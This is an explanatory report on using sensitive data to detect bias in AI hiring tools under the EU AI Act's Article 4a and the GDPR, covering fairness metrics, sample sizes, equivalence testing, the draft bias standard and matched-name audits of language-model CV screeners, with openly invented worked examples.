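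Removing ethnicity from a system's inputs does not rule out ethnic bias, because other inputs can stand in for it. Van Bekkum gives an example based on a Dutch audit. A government body looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. Its system uses their age, their type of education and the distance to their parents' home. These inputs don't include ethnicity, but together they might predict it, and the body can find out whether they do only if it knows the ethnicity of at least some students.

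Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban, but consent is often invalid where an organisation has power over the person it asks. A job applicant, for example, may not feel free to refuse. This created a serious problem for some organisations, including the dating app Breeze. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze that it had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum points out that the AI Act's original exception did not help Breeze because it covered only high-risk systems, and dating apps are not high-risk.

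### The six conditions of Article 4a

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* replaced that exception in July 2026. Paragraph 1 allows providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Paragraph 2 extends this to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The CV company, a dating app and an employer that uses the CV company's tool can therefore all rely on Article 4a. They must comply with the GDPR and meet six further conditions.

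| Condition | What the CV company could do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try a test without sensitive data first and keep the results |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the data out of reach of the team that trains the model |
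| (c) Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | Authorise two named analysts and log every query |
| (d) No transfer to other parties or access by them | Keep individual records in-house and give employers only totals |
| (e) Deletion once the bias has gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | Write down the reasons before the test starts |

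Condition (d) bars an employer that collects ethnicity data under Article 4a from passing on the individual records. This is a practical problem because employers are in contact with applicants and the CV company usually is not. Either the company collects the data itself, or employers run the test and send back totals. Condition (e) makes repeated testing harder because the company must delete the data once it has corrected a bias. If it corrects one in version 3 of its tool, it may have to collect new data to test version 4.

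The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed the requirement that processing be "strictly necessary" from the law. It required only that processing be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everybody else. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection bodies recommended the stricter test for everyone, and lawmakers put it in the paragraphs covering both groups.

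Van Bekkum explains that under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, strict necessity requires a precise purpose and the least intrusive method that works. "Measuring whether the tool shortlists qualified applicants of Turkish origin in Germany less often than other qualified applicants" is specific enough for someone to judge what data the test needs, while "checking for bias" would be too vague. If a sample would be enough, the company should not process everybody's data.

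Paragraph 2 states that it creates no obligation to detect and correct bias. An employer may therefore use sensitive data to test the CV tool, but Article 4a does not require it to. The provider's duty comes from Article 10 and starts in December 2027.

To process special-category data, an organisation needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR as well as an exception for that data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers. An employer with no duty to test cannot use that basis, and a provider probably cannot either until Article 10 applies. A private company may have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which gives people a right to object. If many do, the remaining sample may no longer be representative. Joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) should cover bias detection, and IAPP's *A view from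 Brussels* reported that the final version could come by the end of 2026.

It is also debatable whether a provider may use sensitive data to test the finished tool. Van Bekkum read the original exception as covering only biases in the training, validation and testing data, not biases in the model or in how customers use it. A wider reading now seems better, because testing data is meant for evaluating the system and paragraph 2 allows deployers to look for harmful biases without mentioning data sets. Under the narrow reading, an employer could check the tool's decisions for ethnic bias, but the company that built the tool could not.

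### Should the law allow this?

The amendment's recitals describe bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. According to the recitals, harmful bias can come from deployers as well as providers, and from systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess public permit applications. The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle. They acknowledged that processing people's data creates risks for them, but noted that undetected bias may put far more people at risk once the system is on the market.

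Civil society groups opposed the extension. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, warns that Article 4a could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It adds that pseudonymisation is weak protection because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people, and that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems that are exempt from most of the Act. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* argues that the extension conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need. It also argues that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to tackle discrimination.

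The six conditions partly answer ECNL's objections, since an organisation must first consider other data. But the organisation makes that judgement itself, and Article 4a does not require prior approval. Data protection authorities supervise this processing whatever the system's risk category, although they may learn of a problem only after a complaint. The objection about re-identification is the hardest to answer, because a file of 300 applicants may contain only one disabled woman over 55 who speaks Estonian, and someone could still identify her if a code replaced her name.

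The case for allowing the test is even stronger for a tool that affects who gets a job, because without the test a gap between ethnic groups could persist for years and nobody could prove it. But this argument supports a planned test on a limited sample, not a permanent record of applicants' ethnic origins.

### Other ways to obtain the data

Each way of obtaining group data, or of testing without it, introduces its own error. Van Bekkum discusses several methods but does not measure their accuracy, so the figures in this part are invented.

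Voluntary self-report means asking applicants to state their ethnic origin or disability on a separate form. This still involves special-category data, so the company needs to obtain valid consent or rely on Article 4a. The main source of error is that people who answer may differ from people who do not. Suppose the tool shortlists 80% of qualified majority applicants and 65% of qualified minority applicants, and the form goes out after the decision. If 60% of successful minority applicants reply but only 30% of rejected ones do, the shortlisting rate among minority applicants who reply will be 79%. If majority applicants reply at the same rate whatever the outcome, the measured gap will be about 1 point instead of 15. Asking before the decision avoids this distortion, but applicants who expect discrimination may still decline to answer.

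A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold the data. The company could send the office a list of applicants and their results, and the office could match these to its records and return only totals for each group. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, but that condition (d) rules out a data-sharing platform. Matching introduces errors because recent immigrants may be missing from the records. Official categories can also mislead, since a record of country of birth does not identify a person whose grandparents immigrated.

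Proxies are guesses based on other information, usually names or postcodes. Suppose 70% of the applicants whom a name list assigns to a minority really belong to it, as do 3% of the applicants whom it assigns to the majority. If the tool treats wrongly classified people like the rest of their true group, then:

Measured gap = true gap × (0.70 − 0.03)

A true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.7 and fall within the company's 5-point tolerance. A test based on names can also exaggerate the gap. If the tool reacts to the names themselves, minority applicants with majority-sounding names are not penalized, so the gap for the group as a whole is smaller than the one measured.

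Another weakness of postcodes is that published figures on ethnicity by postcode describe everyone who lives in an area, while the audit in the Dutch grant example concerned only students who received grants. Proxies may not avoid the legal problem either, because a guess about an identifiable person's ethnicity is probably special-category data too. Checking how often the guesses are right also requires data on some people's actual ethnicity.

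Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. To generate them, the company needs a smaller sample of real sensitive data, so it may need to rely on Article 4a anyway. The synthetic records also reproduce the sample's errors. If the company generates 10,000 records from 35 real people, it still has information about only 35 people.

Invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name need no personal data and can show whether the tool reacts to names. They cannot show how the tool treats real applicants whose education and careers also differ.

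For the CV company, the best source of group data is usually the applicants themselves, who can report their group before the decision on a form that recruiters never see. Guessing groups from names is useful for a first check, and a large gap between groups is a good reason to investigate further. A small gap is weak evidence against bias unless the company knows how often the guesses are wrong.

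### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose the tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, and the company wants to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With *n* qualified applicants in each group, the margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

Setting the margin to 0.05 gives an *n* of about 490 qualified group members. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and 35% of its members are qualified, only 1.75% of all applicants are qualified members of the group, so finding 490 of them takes about 28,000 applicants.

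The company can reduce this number by comparing the small group with all other qualified applicants instead of only 490. If 35% of the others are also qualified, about 260 members of the small group are enough, and the company needs roughly 15,000 applicants. For ethnicity or disability, this is a trade-off under the strict necessity test, because the company asks fewer people for sensitive data but keeps more of the majority's records.

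If the margin of error is 5 points and the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points against the group to 2 points in its favour. Part of that range exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, so the company would need a larger sample or a smaller measured gap to show that the tool meets the tolerance.

### When the numbers are out of reach

Few employers receive 15,000 applications for similar jobs. With 2,000 applicants, the company could expect 35 qualified members of the small group, and the margin of error would be about 14 points even if it compared them with everyone else.

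The company can look for members of the group instead of waiting for them to apply. It could pay several hundred qualified people for their CVs and run these through the tool. Consent is also more credible because these people are not seeking a job from the company. However, their CVs may be more polished than those of real applicants, so the company should compare the two sets.

The company can also pool data from several employers. Fourteen employers with 2,000 applicants each would provide 28,000. If the test involves special-category data, each employer can count its own results and send the company only totals, provided the numbers are large enough that nobody can identify individuals. But a pooled average can hide a severe problem at one employer, so the company should check whether results vary widely between employers.

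Merging small groups also increases the sample size, but it can hide bias. If the tool favours applicants from one minority and penalises those from another, the combined figure may look normal. Accepting a wider margin and reporting it is less risky. A margin of 10 points requires only a quarter as many people, about 7,000 applicants in the original calculation, and can still reveal a very large gap.

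If even that is impossible, the company can test pairs of invented CVs, examine which features lower the scores, and ask people from the group to review rejected applications. Article 10(2)(h) also requires the company to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them. If it cannot fill a serious gap, it should warn employers or stop offering the tool for the jobs or countries concerned. If it has tested only 35 people and found no clear difference, it should record the result in the risk register as "not established" rather than "pass".

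## Measuring differences between groups

Once the CV company knows which groups to compare and who belongs to them, it has to decide what to measure. It could check whether the tool shortlists women at the same rate as men, whether it shortlists qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, or whether shortlisted women are as likely to be qualified as shortlisted men. The same tool can pass one of these checks and fail another.

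### Four measures

In this invented test, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for similar jobs. A panel reads every CV and judges 300 of the women and 400 of the men to be qualified. The tool shortlists 210 of the qualified women and 70 of the other 700. It shortlists 320 of the qualified men and 60 of the other 600.

| Measure | Formula | Women | Men | Criterion that equalises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
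| Selection rate | shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 280 ÷ 1,000 = 28% | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | qualified and shortlisted ÷ all qualified | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% | 320 ÷ 400 = 80% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | unqualified and shortlisted ÷ all unqualified | 70 ÷ 700 = 10% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | Predictive equality |
| Precision | qualified and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 210 ÷ 280 = 75% | 320 ÷ 380 = 84% | Predictive parity |

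The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool shortlists, whether or not they are qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people it shortlists, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it shortlists. Precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The names of the criteria come from *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) also has a section on "equalized odds", which requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to match across groups.

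The tool satisfies predictive equality and fails the other three criteria. Its seller could truthfully advertise that unqualified women and unqualified men have the same chance of getting through, even though the tool rejects 30% of qualified women and only 20% of qualified men.

Precision is the easiest of the four measures to misread. The tool misses qualified women more often than qualified men, but a recruiter who saw only the precision figures might conclude that it is too generous to women, because a shortlisted woman is less likely to be qualified than a shortlisted man. Precision is lower for women partly because there are fewer qualified women to find.

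### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. For any group, let *p* be the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The shortlist consists of qualified people, who make up *p* × *t* of all applicants, and unqualified people, who make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Therefore:

Selection rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

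Precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men but *p* differs, the selection rates can match only if *t* = *f*. The tool is then useless, because it shortlists unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

For precision, it helps to look at the number of qualified people on the shortlist for each unqualified one:

Qualified : unqualified = *pt* / (1 − *p*)*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*t* / *f*]

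If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this ratio is higher in the group with a larger share of qualified people, and so is precision. The exception is a tool that never shortlists an unqualified person. Its *f* is zero and its precision is 100% for both groups, but their selection rates still differ. So when *p* differs, the four criteria can't all hold unless the tool shortlists nobody, which leaves precision undefined.

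Suppose the company retrains the tool so that it also finds 80% of qualified women, with no change in the false positive rate. It now shortlists 240 qualified women and 70 others. The selection rate for women rises to 31% and precision rises to 77%, but each is still lower than the figure for men by 7 points.

The company could close the precision gap by shortlisting 45 unqualified women instead of 70. But an unqualified woman would then have a 6% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 10% for an unqualified man. Equal selection rates would require shortlisting 380 women, although only 300 women are qualified. Even a tool that shortlisted all 300 would have to add 80 unqualified women, so precision for women could not exceed 79%.

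### Matching the measure to the decision

Napolitano argues that no single criterion is right, because the choice depends on what people value and what kind of society they want. A provider can still usually rule out some measures by asking who suffers from each kind of mistake and which mistakes it can detect from its records.

In recruitment, the most serious mistake for applicants is rejecting someone who is qualified. The invented risk register therefore uses the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists. But somebody has to decide who is qualified, and if their judgement is biased in the same way as the tool, the test will understate the problem. Suppose the panel overlooked another 100 qualified women because they had career breaks, and the tool shortlisted only 10 of them. Counting these women would lower the true positive rate for women to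 55% (220 out of 400) and widen the gap from 10 points to 25.

The selection rate avoids this difficulty because an employer can calculate it from the shortlist and the list of applicants, without having to judge the applicants. On its own, however, it is a poor target. The company could equalise selection rates by picking 380 women at random, but it would find only about 114 of the 300 qualified women. The most sensible approach for the CV tool is to set the main tolerance on the true positive rate and report the selection rate beside it. If selection rates differ widely while true positive rates match, the company should examine its definition of "qualified" before accepting the result.

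A dispute over Facebook's job advertisements shows why this choice matters. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. According to Napolitano, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found the delivery of job advertisements discriminatory in 2025. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. On that view, the right comparison is between equally interested women and men, much as the true positive rate compares equally qualified women and men. But past clicks, like past hires, may reflect old stereotypes about jobs.

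Credit scoring is different because a lender learns only whether the people it lends to repay. It can calculate precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, from its own loan records, but it cannot directly measure how many creditworthy people it has refused. Equal precision across groups is therefore a convenient criterion, but it can hide a serious disadvantage. Suppose two groups each contain 500 creditworthy applicants. The lender approves 400 people from one group and 200 from the other, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. Precision is equal, yet the lender has approved 72% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and only 36% in the second.

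A lender should therefore also try to estimate the true positive rate, for example by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants or by finding out whether people it refused repaid loans elsewhere. The random sample costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they cannot afford. Such debts are also a reason to compare false positive rates in credit, since approval can harm an applicant who will default.

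In fraud detection, the main harm is to honest people who are flagged and then face an investigation or lose a payment, so the false positive rate is a natural measure to compare between groups. It is also fairly easy to estimate. Because fraud is usually rare, an agency can approximate the rate by dividing the number of people it flagged and then cleared by the size of the whole group. The true positive rate is much harder to measure because it requires investigating a random sample of people the system did not flag.

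However, even when false positive rates are equal, a flag can be much weaker evidence of fraud in one group than in another. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent in one group and 2% in the other, and an agency's system flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones in both. Of the flagged claims, 14% are fraudulent in the group with less fraud and 25% in the group with more. An investigator who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will be unfair to the group with less fraud. The recorded fraud rates may also be wrong if the agency used to investigate one group more often, because it will have found more of that group's fraud.

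### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test for discrimination in hiring comes from the United States, where federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on machine-learning software for human resources, lists this figure, the "impact ratio", among the key metrics for auditing bias. It advises employers to scrutinise how vendors assess the ratio, since employers remain liable for adverse impacts.

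The CV tool's ratio is 28 ÷ 38, or 0.74, so it fails. After the retraining described above, the ratio would be 31 ÷ 38, or 0.82, and it would pass. Neither result is conclusive even under the American guidelines, because a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. The tool rejects 72% of women and 62% of men, a ratio of 0.86 (62 ÷ 72), so it would pass a four-fifths test applied to rejections instead of selections. The rule is lenient when most people succeed and strict when few do. Selection rates of 90% and 73% pass despite a 17-point gap, while rates of 3% and 2% fail with a gap of one point.

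The four-fifths rule has no legal standing in the EU. The directives on equal treatment define indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts one group at a "particular disadvantage", with no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British law that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court thought that these figures did not, on the face of it, show that a "considerably smaller percentage" of women qualified, but it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence if it persisted over a long period. The reliability of the statistics can matter too. A provider may use 0.8 as a warning sign, but a ratio of 0.82 does not rule out indirect discrimination.

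### How certain is the gap?

Another 2,000 applicants would produce somewhat different figures. The earlier formula for the margin of error assumed equal rates and groups of equal size. For a gap between any two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

Gap ± 1.96 × √(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂)

The true positive rates are 0.7 and 0.8, and the groups contain 300 and 400 qualified people. The square root is 0.033 and the margin is 6.5 points, so the interval around the 10-point gap runs from 3.5 to 16.5 points. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap.

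The register's 5-point tolerance applies to the true positive rate. Applied to all four measures for comparison, it gives these results:

| Measure | Gap in points (men minus women) | 95% interval | Result against a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 10 | 5.9 to 14.1 | Exceeds it |
| True positive rate | 10 | 3.5 to 16.5 | Not shown to meet it |
| False positive rate | 0 | −3.3 to 3.3 | Meets it |
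| Precision | 9 | 3.0 to 15.5 | Not shown to meet it |

The interval for the gap in true positive rates excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval also includes values below 5, so the company cannot be 95% confident that the true gap exceeds its tolerance. This uncertainty does not justify passing the tool, because the company has to show that the gap is within the tolerance, and the best estimate is twice the tolerance.

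A 5-percentage-point tolerance would be too lenient for the false positive rate. With rates of 10% and 15%, unqualified people in one group would get through 1.5 times as often as those in the other, and the tool could still pass. The company should set a tolerance for each measure, considering how high the rates are.

Many bias tests check only whether a difference is "statistically significant", meaning that the interval excludes zero. This rewards companies for testing too few people. Suppose the company had tested a tenth as many applicants and the tool had shortlisted 21 of 30 qualified women and 32 of 40 qualified men. The rates would still be 70% and 80%, but the interval would run from about −11 to 31 points. The company could report that it had found no significant difference, although its data would be compatible with a gap of 30 points. In a very large sample, such as 30,000 qualified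 women and 40,000 qualified men, a gap of 1 point would be statistically significant but well within the tolerance.

The better approach is equivalence testing, which starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and checks whether the data rule this out. The tool passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points. A 95% interval is stricter, but analysts often use a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error.

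The company could have calculated before collecting any data that its planned sample was too small for an equivalence test. With 300 qualified women and 400 qualified men, and true positive rates near 80%, the 95% interval would extend 6 points either side of the measured gap. Even a measured gap of zero would not have passed, and a 90% interval would also have been slightly too wide. To pass with a measured gap of 2 points, the company would need about 1,370 qualified people in each group.

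Intervals of this kind don't account for mistakes by the panel, or for differences between the people in the test and the people who will apply next year. If the panel overlooked 100 qualified women, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

### What the draft bias standard requires

Article 10 of the AI Act does not mention any of these measures and, as *Standardised bias?* explains, leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The relevant draft standard, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the draft standard on data quality, prEN 18284, makes normative reference to prEN 18283. Companies that work mainly from prEN 18284 therefore also need to follow the relevant parts of prEN 18283 to comply with prEN 18284.

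According to Napolitano, the draft requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter. For each risk, the provider must choose a metric and justify the choice, and it must set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records these decisions in a "bias profile", which is part of the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

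For the CV tool, one entry in the profile might list qualified women as the group at risk and the true positive rate as the metric, because the worst harm is losing the chance of an interview. It would include the 5-point tolerance, the reasons for it and the date the company set it. It should also include who decides which applicants are qualified, since the result depends on that judgement.

Under the draft, the provider has to show that its system is acceptable. This requirement fits equivalence testing much better than a search for significant differences. However, a provider that cannot find enough disabled applicants to prove equivalence may be tempted to leave disability out of the profile or to set a very wide tolerance. The duty to start from the Charter's list makes an omission easier to spot, and the duty to give reasons should make it easier to spot a tolerance as wide as 20 points.

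The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Suppose the retrained CV tool shortlists 80% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, and recruiters then interview 70% of the shortlisted women and 90% of the shortlisted men. Overall, 56% of qualified women and 72% of qualified men get an interview, a gap the provider could miss while passing both mandatory tests.

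The distinction can reasonably be defended because the provider controls the tool's output, while the employer makes the final decision and holds the records. Before release, only trials can provide real-world outcomes to measure. But the way the tool presents its ranking can influence recruiters. A careful provider would therefore keep the practice exercise in its risk register and ask employers for interview figures after release, even if the final standard leaves this optional.

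The draft may also fail to cover intended bias. ETUC describes its scope as bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. The abstract in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less restrictive, since it "includes" bias they do not want without limiting the scope to it. If the CV company deliberately rewards uninterrupted employment, it could argue that the resulting gap between women and men is part of its specification and so outside the standard. That argument would be weak under Article 10, which makes no exception for intended bias. The final text should make clear that the standard covers intended bias.

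### Choices that applicants never see

Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Napolitano objects that people affected by a system have some rights to transparency and explanation, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose and why, what biases it found or how much bias it considers acceptable. Finding discrimination then depends on somebody investigating or complaining. Global Witness investigated Facebook on its own initiative, and the Court of Justice ruled on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA only because a person who had been refused credit challenged the decision.

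Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups, so an employer should receive some of the test results. Authorities can demand the whole file on the system. An individual applicant might gain little from these results, because a 10-point gap between groups does not show whether the tool misjudged their CV.

These replies do not help trade unions, equality bodies and other organisations that could use the figures. Such organisations could compare the tolerances of competing tools, or ask why one provider accepts a gap of 15 points when another accepts 5. Publishing the metric, the tolerance and the overall result would not reveal how the tool scores a CV, so it would hardly help applicants game the tool. However, results for very small groups could identify individuals, and comparisons between tools may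 mislead if one company tested its tool on applicants for warehouse jobs and another on applicants to law firms.

### Standards drafted in private

Outsiders also have little access to the meetings where experts decide what a bias profile must contain. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards count as EU law and that large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the public to be able to see the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It also wanted rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

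The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It argued that until then, the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, and that the Commission reviews each standard before citation. Parliament and member states can object afterwards. The Commission considered the rules for expert groups unsuitable because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems, and much of the necessary expertise with them.

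The public enquiry is a real safeguard. ETUC reported that the draft on quality management failed to win enough support from national standards bodies in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The committee had to revisit the text before it became EN 18286. But outsiders see only the finished proposal in an enquiry. Someone who thinks that tests of real-world outcomes should be mandatory can say so, but can't find out who argued against them or why.

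On the balance of interests, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This appears to be the survey that ETUC describes, which had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and no guarantee that they were representative. If these groups made up just over half of respondents, and all 49 people who did not respond worked for industry, their true share of eligible participants would be about 38%. A head count also does not measure influence. The Commission funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations to take part in standardisation, but acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for them to contribute.

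The Commission's review before citation could be especially important for the bias standard. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests to be reproducible. A standard that lets each provider choose its own metric and tolerance is in tension with these requirements. The best defence is that a choice is not arbitrary if the provider must justify it in writing beforehand, but this holds only if the final text sets out what counts as a justification. Otherwise, two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool and both claim to have followed the standard.

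The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their work was meaningful and that it was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless asked it to use the means it has to encourage those bodies to be more transparent, and made suggestions. The request does not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. It also remains legally unsettled whether the public interest requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho pointed out in an April letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that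 the Court of Justice had taken no position on this.

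## Testing language models for unequal treatment

Suppose the CV company built its tool on a large language model from an AI laboratory. For each applicant, the tool sends the model the CV, the job advertisement and written instructions (the prompt), and the model returns a score and a short explanation. The company still has to compare how often the tool shortlists real women and men, but it needs further tests because of how language models work.

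The same CV may get different scores on different runs, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Scores can also shift when an employer rewords an advertisement or the company edits its prompt. The explanation is free text, so it may describe women and men differently even when their scores match. The company usually cannot search the training data for the cause of a bias, because the laboratory trained the model.

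### How a matched-input test works

In a matched-input test, the company changes only a signal of group membership in a CV, such as the name, and checks whether the result changes. Both versions describe the same qualifications, so nobody has to decide who is qualified. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical applications under different names.

1. The company collects CVs like those its customers receive, for several kinds of job. Many should be borderline, because the tool will shortlist an outstanding applicant under any name.
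2. It makes versions of each CV with names from different groups, using several names per group in case one has unusual associations. Email addresses and pronouns must match the new name.
3. It runs every version through the finished tool, with the real prompt and settings, and repeats each run several times.
4. It compares the versions of each CV with one another and then combines these differences across all CVs.

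In this invented example, the company runs 1,000 CVs once under a man's name and once under a woman's name.

| | Woman's version shortlisted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version shortlisted | 290 | 50 |
| Man's version rejected | 20 | 640 |

The tool shortlists 34% of the men's versions and 31% of the women's. Only the 70 pairs with different results reveal anything about the gap. McNemar's test, which Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used for their hiring audit, checks whether chance could explain the 50–20 split:

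χ² = (|50 − 20| − 1)² / (50 + 20) = 12.0

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. With 1,000 unrelated men and 1,000 unrelated women, the same rates would give an interval from about −1 to 7 points, so pairing makes the test much more precise.

The company should also run each CV twice under the same name to measure how often decisions change at random. Suppose 6% do. That is close to the 7% that changed when the name did, but random changes should favour the man and the woman equally often. The evidence of bias is that the man's version won 50 times and the woman's only 20. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research on clinical AI agents in which exact repeats produced a different action between 2.5% and 23.7% of the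 time, depending on the model.

Repeating runs does not replace collecting more CVs. Ten runs of 100 CVs contain much less information than one run of 1,000, because results for the same CV resemble one another. Gao and colleagues tested four pairs of applicants for each job advertisement, so they treated each advertisement as a single unit when they calculated their confidence intervals.

A test that finds no unequal treatment may be too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked their test by adding known disparities to a set of rankings. Their analysis measured an added difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. The CV company could do the same by lowering the scores of some of the women's versions and checking whether its analysis detects the change.

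The whole interval in the example lies within the risk register's 5-point tolerance, but the company set that tolerance for real applicants, whose CVs differ in many ways. In a matched test, only the name differs systematically, so the name is why 30 fewer women's versions reached the shortlist. This test should therefore have a much tighter tolerance.

### What a name signals

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as sex and ethnic origin. They can also suggest age. Most Germans would expect Helga to be older than Leon, so a company that compares these two names cannot tell whether its tool reacts to sex or to age. It should choose names that were popular in the same years and among families of similar income, and check whether the result depends on any single name.

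The choice of demographic signal also affects test results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They indicated the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Names from different lists changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99, but the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals pointed to bias in favour of Black users and others to bias against them.

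A tool that ignores names may therefore still react to an applicant's writing style, university or clubs. The CV company should test these separately, although some are also qualifications. For example, a higher score for an applicant who speaks Turkish may be justified if the job involves Turkish customers. The company also needs test names and groups that suit its own markets, because most published research uses American ones.

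### What studies of hiring have found

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, and the three hiring studies already mentioned reached different conclusions.

| Study | Models | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Mainly CVs from information technology | Little bias with simple prompts; gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates with realistic ones, favouring Black and female applicants |
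| Gao and colleagues | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 matched pairs per model for race, 48,048 for gender | The 2023 model favours White names by 2.1 points; later ones show no gap or favour Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction for multiple testing |
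| Keita and colleagues | Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each | Salary estimates for men's versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

Studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, although only one of their models dates from 2023. Results can also differ widely within a model family. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no reliable gap. A provider therefore cannot rely on a published result for a similar model.

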